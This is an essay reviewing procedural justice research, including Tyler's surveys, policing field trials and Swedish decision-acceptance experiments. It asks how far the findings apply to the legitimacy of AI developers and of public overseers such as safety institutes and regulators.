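# Procedural Justice and the Legitimacy of AI Developers and Overseers

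## What procedural justice theory says, and who holds power over AI

Procedural justice is the fairness of how someone makes a decision, as distinct from the fairness of what they decide. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, first with students judging imaginary disputes and later with real litigants, drivers, taxpayers and employees. Their main finding is that people will often accept a decision that goes against them if they believe the authority reached it fairly. What people think of an authority also depends on outcome favourability, which is how closely a decision matches what the person judging it wanted, for whatever reason, but fair process has an additional effect of its own.

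A few companies and government bodies now make decisions about AI that affect very large numbers of people, many of whom will dislike the result. Whether a fair process would make those decisions easier to accept depends on what procedural justice theory claims, and on which of its claims hold only when people deal in person with an authority such as a judge or police officer.

### From Thibaut and Walker to the four elements

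The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker started research on procedural justice with experiments published in 1975. They asked American students to imagine various conflicts and several ways of settling them, leaving out words such as "judge" and "lawyer" to avoid suggesting a real legal system. A strong majority thought the fairest was the adversarial procedure, in which an advocate for each side presents evidence and a third party decides. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of the field's first three decades, reports that later studies found the same preference in European countries whose own courts work differently, though people with a strong bargaining position often prefer to keep control of the decision.

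Thibaut and Walker explained the preference by separating two kinds of control. Process control is influence over the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker hears, and decision control is influence over the final result. Two people who bargain with each other keep both. In mediation, they give up some process control but keep decision control. In an adversarial trial, they let someone else decide but still present their own cases. They have neither kind of control when an inquisitor both investigates and decides. The students were willing to let a stranger decide as long as each side could present its case. Most researchers now use the term "voice" for the chance for those affected to state their views before a decision.

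Gerald Leventhal, another psychologist, drew up a different list in 1980, with the allocation of rewards and resources in mind. A fair procedure treats people alike and stays the same over time (consistency), keeps out favouritism (bias suppression), makes good decisions (accuracy), allows mistakes to be corrected (correctability), involves the people affected (representation) and meets general moral standards (ethicality). The psychologist Tom Tyler tested both lists in a Chicago survey of people who had dealt with the police or the courts. In *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), he remarked on how little the lists overlap; only representation appears in both.

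In 1988 Tyler and Allan Lind offered a new explanation of why fair treatment by authorities matters to people. Belonging to a group brings benefits people can't get alone, but it also means letting others make decisions, and they may neglect or exploit you. So people treat the way authorities behave toward them as evidence of their standing in the group. They look for signs that an authority is neutral, can be trusted, and regards them as full members, which it shows largely through politeness and respect. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) found that these concerns worked in much the same way among German, Japanese and Hong Kong students.

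By the time Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, set the theory out for police forces, it had settled into four elements:

- **Voice.** People can tell their side before the authority decides. They also want a say while it is still drawing up its policies.
- **Neutrality.** The authority decides consistently, on facts and stated rules, without favouring a party or its own interest.
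- **Respect.** It treats people with courtesy and dignity and observes their rights.
- **Trustworthy motives.** People conclude that it sincerely wants what is best for them, usually because it has listened and has explained why it cannot do everything they asked.

Tyler's *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* groups voice and neutrality under decision-making, and respect and trust under interpersonal treatment. A company that publishes rules for its AI model can work on decision-making from a distance, but good interpersonal treatment is harder to provide to millions of strangers. Tyler does not list Leventhal's correctability separately, so an authority could do well on all four elements and still offer no appeal.

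Tyler and colleagues treat transparency, meaning disclosure of how and why a decision was made, as a support for neutrality rather than as one of the four elements. Openness about the rules and the reasoning helps people see that an officer is not acting on personal bias, but only if the reasoning holds up to scrutiny. A company that candidly discloses how commercial pressure settled a safety question is being transparent, but its disclosure shows that the decision was not neutral.

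### From treatment to compliance

The theory's practical appeal lies in what is supposed to follow from fair treatment. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority has the right to decide and that they ought to obey it or defer to it. The causal chain runs like this:

treatment → perceived fairness → perceived legitimacy → acceptance, compliance and cooperation

Fair treatment, perceived fairness, legitimacy and compliance do not always occur together. An authority may behave fairly without anyone noticing. People may also obey an authority they despise because they fear punishment, so compliance is a poorer sign of legitimacy than willing acceptance.

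Some of the better evidence for the chain as a whole comes from civil courts, where people had money at stake. Lind and three colleagues (1993) pooled data on litigants in US federal courts who had to go through arbitration but could reject the award and go to trial. Their decisions to accept or reject the award were more strongly associated with how fair they thought the hearing was (standardised coefficient .47, where zero means no link) than with the size of the award (.20). The study measured real behaviour, but its findings are correlational.

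Researchers have disputed the direction of the middle link, between perceived fairness and legitimacy, since 1989, when the political scientist James Gibson argued that people who already think an institution is legitimate assume that its procedures are fair. In a national survey, Gibson found a correlation of .42 between perceived fairness and legitimacy, .15 between legitimacy and acceptance, and an insignificant .05 between fairness and acceptance. Tyler and a co-author replied that this is what the chain predicts. If fairness affects acceptance only through legitimacy, the correlation between fairness and acceptance should equal the product of the other two correlations, and .42 × .15 is about .06.

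The arithmetic is right, but it can't settle the argument, because the same multiplication would also give .06 if legitimacy came first and shaped both of the other judgements. MacCoun thinks Tyler's later evidence makes that reading a sound one, but also that causation almost surely runs both ways. If so, an institution that people distrust from the start will get less credit for the same fair procedure than one they already accept.

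### Why people care about process

Thibaut and Walker gave an instrumental account, in which people value fair process because it gives them some control over the outcome or corrects mistakes. Lind and Tyler gave a relational account, in which people value it because it shows that they are respected members of the group. Both accounts are compatible with the basic finding, so finding cases where they predict different results takes some care.

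In the 1980s, New Jersey began sending small car-accident suits to a short, non-binding arbitration hearing, hoping to clear its courts. Cases took longer instead. The share that ended in private settlement fell from 92% to 45%, because people who would once have settled now wanted the hearing. In surveys, they rated telling their side of the story above winning or saving money. Their motive seems relational, but it could also be instrumental, since a hearing is a chance to do better than the settlement on offer.

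Cases where people can voice their views but have no chance of changing the outcome offer a cleaner test of the two accounts. Such voice should be worthless on the instrumental account, but on the relational account it should still help if the authority listens with evident respect. MacCoun concludes that the effects Thibaut and Walker discovered have proved very robust, while their explanation of those effects "has fared less well".

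The accounts also differ on whether it matters which group the authority belongs to. If people value fair process as a sign of membership, they should care less about it when the authority belongs to another group, and there is evidence that they do. In studies of American workplaces and of English teachers in Japan, people cared more about fair treatment in conflicts within their own group and more about a favourable result in conflicts with outsiders. In an ethnically mixed group of union members, fair procedure generally went with willingness to accept a supervisor's decision, except among those who identified strongly with their minority and only weakly with America.

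This makes the theory hard to apply to AI companies. A police force can claim to act for a city, but it is much less obvious what group a Californian company and its users in Lagos or Leeds both belong to. Under the relational account, people who see the company as an outsider pursuing its own profit should judge it mainly by what they get from it. A national regulator has a stronger claim to act for its own citizens, but little claim to act for people in other countries.

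Tyler, Huo and Lind (1999) found that people choosing a procedure beforehand preferred the one they expected to give them the best outcome, but once they knew the outcome, they judged the procedure by how it had treated them. Surveys about how AI should be governed in future therefore measure preferences formed before the outcome, whereas most of the classic court and police studies measured judgments made after it.

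### Belief in legitimacy and the real thing

Everything so far concerns whether people believe an authority is legitimate. Normative legitimacy is whether it actually has the right to decide, regardless of what people believe. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that writers on technology keep confusing the two, and they name Volkswagen as a company where the two differed. Until September 2015, Volkswagen had a good public reputation, even though it was selling diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Public belief changed when the story broke, but by then the company had not deserved the public's trust for years.

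Fair treatment can help to open such a gap. Tyler and colleagues describe a study in which people watched videos of police encounters and judged whether the officer had broken the law. How fairly the officer behaved influenced their judgments more than whether the officer's action was legal. MacCoun tells a story about a judge who held a settlement conference without the clients and reached terms that both lawyers liked. One lawyer warned that the plaintiff might refuse because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on a robe, brought the plaintiff into an empty courtroom, sat her in the witness chair and let her talk, after which she agreed to the settlement.

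Philosophers disagree about what a hearing is for. Meyerson, Mackenzie and MacDermott (2021), in *Procedural Justice and Relational Theory*, contrast two views. Instrumentalists such as Ronald Dworkin value a hearing because it guards against mistakes about people's rights, while "dignitarians" such as Jeremy Waldron think it is owed to anyone capable of explaining themselves, even when their guilt is certain. Their relational view also demands respect for the person, and holds that this includes respect for people's emotions and social ties. Although these philosophers share some terms with psychologists, they are making claims about what makes a procedure just, which surveys can't settle.

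Stone and Mittelstadt argue that before asking whether someone uses power fairly, we should ask whether they should have it at all, which is the question of legitimacy. Anyone who debates a company's fairness without asking about its right to decide has already conceded that right. Stone and Mittelstadt examine three possible grounds for it: the consent of those affected, reasons that everyone could accept, and democratic authorisation. They think new relations of power need justification, but an employer hiring staff under ordinary employment law already has the authority it needs. Although they write about automated decisions on matters such as bail and loans, their argument seems to apply more strongly to a company that decides by itself whether to release a system that might endanger people who never agreed to use it.

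### The companies and the bodies that oversee them

AI developers are the companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that build the most capable AI models. They choose which models to train, when to release them, which requests the models should refuse and, to a large extent, what outsiders learn about them.

Overseers are public bodies that test, investigate or regulate those companies. Some are safety institutes, which test advanced models but usually cannot block them. Britain founded its institute in November 2023. It is now called the AI Security Institute and is a directorate of the government's science and technology department. The institute evaluates models before release, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot legally compel a company to share a model and depends on companies' goodwill. They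 also count ten other countries with similar bodies. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce and has also tested models under voluntary agreements with developers.

Regulators have legal powers over AI companies. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, which allows the Commission to demand information and impose fines. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which also covers AI companies.

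### Three relations of power

Much of the best-known research on procedural justice concerns one relationship, between a police officer and a member of the public. AI involves three relationships. Developers hold power over the public through the products they release and the risks they take. Overseers also hold power over the public, because they decide which risks people will live with, and they have power, or at least influence, over developers. None of these relationships closely resembles a police stop, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

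| | Police stop | Developer over public | Overseer over public | Overseer over developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face encounter | Yes | No; people deal with a product | Rarely | Often, between staff |
| Who feels the decision | Mainly one person | All users at once, and many non-users | Everyone under its protection at once | One company, or all of them when it sets rules |
| Duty to obey | Yes, on the spot | None beyond terms of use | Little or none | Yes towards regulators; none to give the UK institute a model |
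| When the outcome is known | Usually within minutes | Perhaps not for years | Perhaps not for years | A fine is known at once; any gain in safety perhaps not for years |

The lack of a personal encounter is only a limited problem for applying the theory to AI. Tyler and colleagues report that people's overall impression of how the police behave contributes more to police legitimacy than their own last meeting with an officer, and that having a say in policy adds to legitimacy separately from fair treatment on the street. Decisions about AI are more like police policy than a police stop. But when a decision affects everyone at once, there can't be a hearing for each person, so voice has to come through a few representatives, and other people have to believe that someone spoke for them.

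Where people have no duty to obey, the outcome that legitimacy is supposed to produce also changes. People don't comply with OpenAI the way a driver complies with a police officer. The company can instead gain or lose their acceptance, which affects whether they use its products, leave it alone, or press their representatives to restrain it. The relationship between a safety institute and a developer depends entirely on cooperation, so the theory should apply fairly strongly there. However, a company may give an institute access for reasons unrelated to fair treatment, such as the hope of heading off stricter law.

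The long wait for outcomes could make process matter more. Lind and Kees van den Bos have argued that people who cannot tell how a decision will turn out judge it by the fairness of the process instead. They have shown in the laboratory that voice has less effect once people know other people's outcomes or already know whether to trust the authority. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's *An integrative framework* (1996) found across 45 studies that fair process has its strongest effect when outcomes are poor. Someone judging a decision to release a powerful model has little but the process to go on, and would also find it hardest in that situation to tell a fair process from one that only looks fair. Most direct tests of Lind and van den Bos's idea, however, have taken place in laboratories.

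Procedural justice research began with Thibaut and Walker's work on courtrooms, and Lind and colleagues observed that it had concentrated from the outset on third parties who step into other people's disputes. An AI developer also differs from these third parties because it weighs the safety of its own product against its own revenue. An overseer is closer to being a third party, since it stands between the company and the public, and it owes both a hearing. Long private meetings with a developer's staff may give the developer the voice it wants, but they may look like favouritism to members of the public who were not there.

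## Surveys and field trials in policing

Much of the case that fair treatment leads people to obey the law goes back to Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, quote its premise that people who see legal authorities as more legitimate "are less likely to break any laws", because they believe they ought to follow them. In 2015 a US presidential task force told police chiefs much the same thing, and by then forces around the world were already working the four elements into their programmes. Policing is a good place to test the theory, because a force can train some of its officers, or have them use a different script with some drivers, and compare the results.

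### From one city to 200,000 respondents

Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke six laws (on speeding, parking, littering, noise, shoplifting and drunk driving), how likely they thought they were to get caught, and whether they thought breaking each law was wrong. To measure legitimacy, he asked how far they felt obliged to obey the law and how much they supported the police and courts. People who saw the authorities as legitimate reported breaking the law less often, even after Tyler controlled for their other answers. Legitimacy mattered more than fear of getting caught, though less than personal morality. Among people who had recently dealt with the police or a court, their view of the authorities' legitimacy depended more on how fair they thought their treatment was than on whether they got what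 they wanted.

The second round of interviews let Tyler check whether people's earlier views were associated with their later behaviour, which a single survey can't do. But he relied on people's own reports of how often they broke the law, and most of the offences were petty. Respect for the authorities may not reduce serious crimes such as burglary in the way it reduces illegal parking.

Across 123 studies of policing, with 200,966 participants, the average correlation between perceived fairness and legitimacy is .41, almost the same as Gibson's figure from 1989. Results vary a lot from study to study. A correlation of .41 means that the two share only about 17% of their variation, so other influences could matter a great deal.

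The same pooled data bear on two versions of the relational account. On the first, fairness should matter more to people who identify strongly with the group the police represent, but it didn't in the 11 samples that allowed a test. On the second, fair treatment strengthens people's sense of belonging, which then raises legitimacy. The data fit this version better, but belonging accounted for only about 15% of the association between fairness and legitimacy (.08 out of .51), and few of the studies checked whether fair treatment came first.

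The link was stronger among younger people and in more developed countries. Research in Ghana and South Africa suggests that where security is poor, people may care more about whether the police are effective than whether they are fair. If the same is true of technology, an AI company with users in many countries can't assume that fair process will matter equally in all of them.

Whether legitimacy leads to obedience is a separate question. Across 64 studies published or conducted between 1990 and early 2018, perceived fairness was associated with legitimacy, and legitimacy with compliance. Fairness also had a weak direct link to compliance, but this was not reliable in the longitudinal studies. That matters less because the chain runs through legitimacy, and both of those links held in the longitudinal data. The bigger weakness is that the longitudinal studies followed people over time without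 changing how the police treated them.

### Which comes first

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep made this objection in a 2017 essay, arguing that nobody had plausibly shown that fairer treatment by the police makes people obey the law. The causation could run backwards, as Gibson had suggested, and people who break the law may also excuse themselves by calling the police unfair and illegitimate. Some other factor, such as upbringing or neighbourhood, could also shape whether people see the police as fair, whether they see them as legitimate, and whether they obey the law.

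Tyler replied the same year and largely agreed, noting how few experiments there were, according to *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory* (Trinkner, 2019). In 2020, Nagin and Telep responded that a shortage of randomised experiments had never been their main point. They think people form their views of the police over a lifetime, from family, community, culture and history, so they would not expect one polite encounter, or several, to change those views much.

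Trinkner tested the reverse-causation part of the argument with teenagers in New Hampshire, who had answered surveys about the police and their own delinquency at three points over the previous 31 months. In a vignette experiment, 393 of them read randomly assigned versions of a short scenario in which Edward asks a police officer for a permit to play music in a park. The officer always refuses, but in some versions he listens to Edward's reasons first, and in others he cuts Edward off. In some versions the police always enforce the rule, and in others a friend got a permit because his parents knew an officer.

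Teenagers' earlier views of the police had practically no association with their ratings of the officer's fairness (standardised coefficients between −.01 and .03). If Gibson was right, those who already thought the police legitimate should have rated him as fairer. Voice had a large effect on the ratings (.46 to .50), as did impartiality (.39). More delinquent teenagers rated him as less fair, but only in two of the three comparisons.

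Ratings of the officer's legitimacy, by contrast, depended both on how he behaved and on what the teenagers already thought of the police, even when they had given those earlier answers nearly three years before. This supports the idea that a distrusted institution gets less credit for the same behaviour. The fairness result is perhaps less secure than it looks, because the vignettes stated outright whether the officer had listened. A real encounter leaves more to interpretation, so earlier opinions can have more influence on how fair the officer seems.

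Evidence on real offenders supports the theory less strongly. *Reassessing the Relationship between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* found that young offenders' views of police legitimacy largely matched their earlier views. It leaves open whether fair policing can build legitimacy among them, although it recommends fairness for its other benefits.

A more recent experiment raises doubts about vignettes. *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance* (2025) gave each of 2,003 American adults one of several versions of a traffic-stop vignette and had them answer some questions in their own words. Better treatment raised legitimacy but had no significant effect on compliance. The study also included placebo tests, which check whether a scenario changes beliefs it should leave alone. These tests and the written answers revealed enough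 problems to weaken any causal claim. Much of the research on AI and fairness also uses vignettes, so the same caution applies there.

### Changing what officers say

The obvious remedy is to change police behaviour and measure the effects. *Legitimacy in Policing* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) pooled 41 evaluations of police programmes that either aimed to raise legitimacy or used at least one of the four elements. The results below are odds ratios, and a ratio above 1 means the programme was associated with better outcomes. If the 95% confidence interval includes 1, the data are also compatible with no effect.

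| Outcome | Evaluations | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction or confidence | 29 | 1.75 | 1.54 to 1.99 |
| Compliance or cooperation | 8 | 1.62 | 1.13 to 2.32 |
| Perceived procedural justice | 14 | 1.47 | 1.16 to 1.86 |
| Perceived legitimacy | 7 | 1.58 | 0.85 to 2.95 |

Under procedural justice programmes, people were more satisfied with the police, saw them as fairer and cooperated more. Only the effect on legitimacy, which is supposed to link fair treatment to cooperation, was uncertain. The programmes had no detectable effect on reoffending in either police records or offenders' own reports.

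Even the positive results are hard to attribute to fairness alone. Mazerolle and colleagues drew the 41 evaluations from 30 documents, of which only four described randomised trials. Twenty concerned some kind of community policing, which could include foot patrols, special task forces or grants to neighbourhoods. Residents who liked seeing officers on foot may have liked having more police around, rather than being treated more fairly.

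A trial in Queensland, Australia, came closer to isolating the effect of what officers say. In *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*, Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, including Tyler, compared two versions of a roadside breath test. Drivers in the control group got the usual instructions on how to blow into the device, which took about 20 seconds on average. In the other group, officers followed a script built on the four elements. According to the police magazine Blue Line, the officer explained that the tests were meant to reduce accidents, mentioned how many people had died in the past year, and said how much officers disliked telling families about a death or injury. The officer then asked the driver to help by driving carefully, and ended with a courtesy such as a compliment on the car. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the encounter and had more general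 trust and confidence in the police.

The result is striking for such a short conversation. But the script also gave drivers more time, more information and a compliment, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the effect came from fairness. And most drivers pass the breath test, so they have no unwelcome decision to accept.

MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, tried to repeat the earlier trial during Police Scotland's road safety campaign in December 2013 and January 2014. They gave officers a checklist of key messages for vehicle stops and a leaflet to hand to drivers, and compared matched units before and after. Drivers stopped this way thought the police were less fair and were less satisfied than drivers given an ordinary stop. Trust and legitimacy did not change.

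MacQueen and Bradford (2016), in *Where did it all go wrong?*, held focus groups with officers to find out why the Scottish trial had gone wrong. Officers described bureaucratic encounters, resistance within police culture, poor communication about the trial, and feeling unfairly treated by the organisation. In their slides on the trial, MacQueen and Bradford doubt that they had replicated the Queensland experiment, and note that Scottish drivers already had a fairly high opinion of the police. They also found it "difficult to separate the intervention from the organization delivering it". An AI company that gives its support staff a fairness script could have the same problem, particularly if the staff think the company treats them badly.

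The Scottish trial failed to produce the fair treatment whose effects it was meant to test, so its result does not refute the theory. Pósch (2018), in *Procedural Justice Theory and the Black Box of Causality*, re-analysed the data with methods that try to trace an effect through its intermediate steps, and concluded that encounters did affect legitimacy through perceived fairness. In further experiments, Pósch found that fair treatment worked by giving people a sense of personal power rather than through their social identity, which does not fit the relational account well. This kind of analysis needs strong assumptions, however. A researcher can randomise which script a driver hears but not how fair the driver finds it, so some other difference between drivers could still explain the link between perceived fairness and legitimacy.

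The newest trial of this kind is more encouraging. In *Enhancing Procedural Justness of Encounters Through Substantiation (EPJETS)* (Sahin, Caplan and colleagues, 2025), officers from two New Jersey police departments stopped 1,423 speeding drivers between November 2022 and June 2024. At each stop, the officer drew a card that determined whether the driver got a normal stop or one with a respectful two-way conversation, local crash statistics and a code for watching the body-camera footage online. Among the 782 drivers who filled in a questionnaire, those who got the new kind of stop rated the police slightly better. On a five-point scale, their ratings averaged 4.88 against 4.79 for the legitimacy of the stop, and 4.43 against 4.31 for the sense of obligation to obey.

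These differences are about a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call small, but ordinary stops already scored 4.79, which left hardly any room to improve. Sahin and colleagues write that their protocol improves compliance with police directives, but they measured only whether drivers felt they ought to comply, minutes after the stop.

The largest difference, about twice the size of the others, was in drivers' ratings of how professional the cameras made the police. A researcher approached drivers immediately after the stop, before staff had processed the footage and put it online, so they were presumably responding to the offer of openness rather than to what the footage showed. AI developers also promise disclosure, and a promise might improve their ratings well before anyone has checked what they disclose.

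### Training officers

Scripts cover only one kind of encounter, whereas training is supposed to change how officers behave in general. For a while, the best evidence that it worked came from Chicago. In 2020 George Wood, Tyler and Andrew Papachristos studied 8,480 police officers there, comparing those who took a procedural justice course early with those who took it later. They reported that the training had cut complaints by 10% and use of force by 6.4% over two years. They later corrected the paper because a statistical problem had inflated the estimates. The corrected analysis left the effect on complaints uncertain and gave at most weak evidence that use of force fell, though the training may still have helped.

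A later trial in Mexico City gives stronger evidence that officers can learn to behave more fairly. Canales, Santini and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors*, randomised 1,854 officers, 966 of whom took the training. Trained officers thought differently about procedural justice and behaved differently towards "mystery shoppers", who posed as ordinary citizens and recorded how officers treated them. The training had more effect on officers whose managers had also taken it, which fits the Scottish officers' complaints about their own organisation. It had less effect on the behaviour of officers who patrolled dangerous areas. Because the trial studied the police, it does not show whether residents came to see the force as more legitimate.

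Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, followed the chain further than anyone else. Telep and Nagin had earlier criticised the evidence, and Weisburd had chaired the national committee that in 2018 found too little evidence to judge whether procedural justice policing works. They picked 120 crime hot spots, each a single residential street segment, in Tucson, Arizona; Cambridge, Massachusetts; and Houston, Texas. Officers with five days of procedural justice training worked in half of the hot spots, and officers with half a day of training on ordinary hot-spot tactics worked in the other half. Only 28 officers took part, matched in pairs and then split at random. The trial ran for nine months in each city.

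Observers who did not know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts and scored 508 interactions with the public. Other researchers, who did not know which group each street was in, interviewed residents before and after. The table below matches the results to the links of the chain. Effect sizes are in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as moderate.

| Link in the chain | Measure | Fair-treatment streets compared with the rest |
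|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Observers' overall fairness score | Fairer (0.39) |
| Perceived fairness | Residents' ratings of police fairness | No clear difference (0.10) |
| Perceived legitimacy | Residents' views of police on their street | No clear difference (−0.11) |
| Perceived legitimacy | Residents' views of police in the city | No clear difference (0.11) |
| Behaviour | Recorded crime incidents | 14% fewer |

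The first and last links changed as the theory predicts, but the middle two did not. If crime fell because residents came to respect the police and so felt more obliged to obey the law, their respect should have risen, but the survey showed no sign of this. Something else may have reduced crime. Weisburd and colleagues say their findings do not support the model, although the trial's results favor the training.

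A defender of the theory could reply that the project's officers supplied only about half to three-fifths of the policing on those streets, so residents also saw many other officers. The survey was also small, with about seven interviews per street. The team designed the trial to detect effects of around 0.2, so it could easily have missed an effect of 0.1. And the residents who answered the door were not necessarily the people committing the crimes.

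Residents did notice some difference. Those on the fair-treatment streets were less likely to say that the police harassed people (−0.47) or used too much force (−0.34). The first result is solid, but the second is weaker than it looks, since it passes the usual threshold for statistical significance only because the team used a one-sided test. It seems people can notice that officers have stopped behaving badly without concluding that the police are fair, let alone that the police have a right to be obeyed.

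Part of the fall in recorded crime may reflect fewer reports, because arrests generate incident reports and the trained officers made over 60% fewer arrests. However, the drop in incidents was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests to begin with, which is evidence against that explanation. Calls from the public, which don't depend on arrests, also fell by about 9%, though that could be due to chance. In the six months after the trial, the gap in recorded incidents was 10% and no longer statistically significant. Crime probably did fall modestly on those streets, but the cause is unknown.

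### Taking the finding out of policing

The best-supported expectation is that an organisation can train staff who hold power over others to listen more and behave more respectfully, provided their managers support this. This is more relevant to AI overseers, whose inspectors and evaluators meet developers' employees, than to developers, who rarely meet their users.

People who get fairer treatment should also think a little better of the encounter. Someone planning a similar reform elsewhere might reasonably hope for an improvement of about a fifth of a standard deviation in what people say straight afterwards, but might also see no improvement, or a decline like the one in the Scottish trial. The policing research gives much less reason to expect that better encounters will make people see the whole institution as legitimate or obey it more. If a survey finds that people who consider OpenAI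 or the EU AI Office fair also consider it legitimate, it will match the policing surveys. It will also leave the same doubt about whether seeing an institution as fair leads people to see it as legitimate or the reverse, so it would not show that a fairer process will change anyone's mind about the institution.

Nagin and Telep's argument about lifetimes suggests that people's views of AI companies may be easier to change than their views of the police, since most people have had only a few years to form an opinion of these companies and have inherited no family stories about them. But people may instead apply what they already think of big business or government, in which case a safety institute starts with whatever reputation the state has.

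Nagin and Telep also doubt that fair policing reduces theft or assault, because laws against these have a legitimacy that doesn't depend on how the police behave. Rules for testing AI models before release lack that long-standing moral backing. They are closer to the parking and speeding rules in Tyler's Chicago survey, where compliance depends more on respect for whoever made the rule. This suggests that an authority's legitimacy could matter more for AI rules than for laws against serious crime, but none of the policing trials tested this.

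## Experiments on fair process and unwelcome public decisions

Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, distinguish policy decisions, which affect many people at once, from implementation decisions, such as an official's refusal of one person's building permit. They point out that most procedural justice research has dealt with implementation. A rule that AI developers must test their models before release is closer to a policy decision, such as a tax rise, than to an implementation decision, such as a police stop.

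They also found a gap in how researchers had tested the theory. Of 500 journal articles they surveyed in 2009, only 52 reported experiments that changed the procedure itself, and only three of those measured whether people accepted the decision. The rest of the research mostly compares how fair people think a procedure is with how they react to the result. A government can't learn from that comparison how much acceptance it would gain by changing the procedure.

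### The Swedish experiments

The team ran 27 experiments in Sweden, mostly with high-school students, then checked whether the results held in a national sample. Eighteen of the experiments used vignettes. In the most common one, respondents said whether they wanted to ban religious symbols, such as veils and crucifixes, from local schools. They then read that experts at the school agency, local politicians or voters in a referendum could make the decision. After learning who had decided and what the decision was, they rated on seven-point scales how fair they thought the process was and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

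The other nine experiments took place in classrooms and involved real money. Each class received an average of about $290, which it could donate to Doctors Without Borders or keep for a party. The students debated for about 20 minutes and stated their preferences, and then the researchers applied a randomly assigned decision procedure. Some classes voted, for example, while others had an expert decide. In one comparison, the experimenters forced some classes to vote again to help the side that had lost the first vote.

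Esaiasson and colleagues used the answers to estimate four causal paths:

- Path A runs from the procedure to perceived fairness.
- Path B runs from perceived fairness to acceptance.
- Path C runs from outcome favourability to perceived fairness, since people who lose may think worse of the process.
- Path D runs from outcome favourability straight to acceptance, since people may reject a decision simply because they dislike it.

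In procedural justice theory, a better procedure wins much acceptance only if paths A and B are both strong. In the first experiment, 312 travellers at Gothenburg's main station read that either a referendum or expert administrators had decided on the ban on religious symbols. The table compares their results with those of the robustness test, in which 1,001 Swedes read that either a referendum or the local council had decided whether to ban begging, which was politically controversial at the time. The scales run from 0 to 1.

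| Effect | Travellers (religious symbols) | National sample (begging) |
|---|---|---|
| A: referendum on perceived fairness | 0.285 | 0.123 |
| B: perceived fairness on acceptance | 0.378 | 0.467 |
| Referendum on acceptance by other routes | −0.011 | −0.034 |
| **Referendum on acceptance, total** | **0.097** | **0.024** |
| C: preferred outcome on perceived fairness | 0.196 | 0.258 |
| D: preferred outcome on acceptance, directly | 0.323 | 0.295 |
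| **Preferred outcome on acceptance, total** | **0.397** | **0.416** |

To get the effect that travels through perceived fairness, multiply the two paths that make it up, then add whatever arrives by another route. For the travellers, the sums are:

Referendum: 0.285 × 0.378 ≈ 0.108, and 0.108 − 0.011 = 0.097

Preferred outcome: 0.196 × 0.378 ≈ 0.074, and 0.074 + 0.323 = 0.397

On the original seven-point scale, a referendum raised acceptance by about 0.6 points, and getting the preferred outcome raised it by about 2.4. In the national sample, the referendum's total effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

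### Why a strong link can leave a weak effect

The 0.378 on path B is the difference in acceptance between someone who thinks the process was completely unfair and someone who thinks it was completely fair. Holding a referendum raised perceived fairness by only 0.285 of the scale, so acceptance rose by 0.285 × 0.378, or about 0.11. Even if a referendum moved everyone from one end of the fairness scale to the other, acceptance would rise by 0.378, slightly less than it rose when people got the outcome they wanted.

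Perceived fairness also depends on whether people get the outcome they want, and no choice of procedure can change that. In 25 of the 27 experiments, people who got their way rated the same process as fairer than people who didn't. A government that surveys its citizens after an unpopular decision will find that those who call the process unfair are also the ones who won't accept the result, but many of them may call it unfair because they lost.

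Even the estimate for path B may be too high. As in the policing trials, the researchers could randomise the procedure but not how fair people found it. They assumed that perceived fairness affects acceptance and never the reverse, which they admit is probably an oversimplification. Someone who has already accepted a decision may call the process fair for that reason.

The outcome had a statistically significant total effect on acceptance in all 27 experiments, and the procedure did in seven. The simple average of the total effects is 0.33 for the outcome and 0.04 for the procedure, so Esaiasson and colleagues understate their results when they describe the outcome's effect as about twice as strong. The 27 comparisons come from only 12 datasets, so they are not all independent, but the procedure did not have the larger effect in any of them.

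Some of the individual comparisons are relevant to AI. Referendums did best, but few governments can hold one on every technical rule. Whether experts or elected representatives decided rarely affected acceptance. When classes could discuss the money before an expert decided, students thought the process fairer (0.166) but were hardly more willing to accept the decision (0.015). Students were 0.135 more accepting when the experimenters stayed neutral than when they rigged the second vote, one of the largest effects. An authority seems to lose more acceptance by openly breaking the rules than it gains from an extra round of consultation.

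Outcomes also had a smaller average effect in the classrooms (0.21) than in the vignettes (0.39). This may be because losing a class party matters little, or because the students had to keep getting along with one another. Real stakes did not increase the effect of the procedure, which was even smaller in the classrooms than in the vignettes.

### Accepting a decision and approving of whoever made it

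The correlational research appears to support the theory much more strongly, and path B explains why. In *The relationship between political procedural justice and attitudes toward the political system*, Gulevich, Borovikova and Rodionova (2023) pooled 69 samples with 50,814 respondents. They found an average correlation of .428 between seeing a political authority's procedures as fair and thinking well of the authority or its decisions, which is close to the figure from the policing surveys. The correlation was similar for students and adults, and did not differ reliably between democracies and authoritarian states. But results varied very widely between studies, and they found signs of publication bias.

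Gulevich and colleagues left out experiments that varied a procedure without asking people how fair it seemed, so their figure measures only the correlation between two opinions. They also left out private companies because they do not represent the state, so the result applies more naturally to the EU AI Office than to OpenAI.

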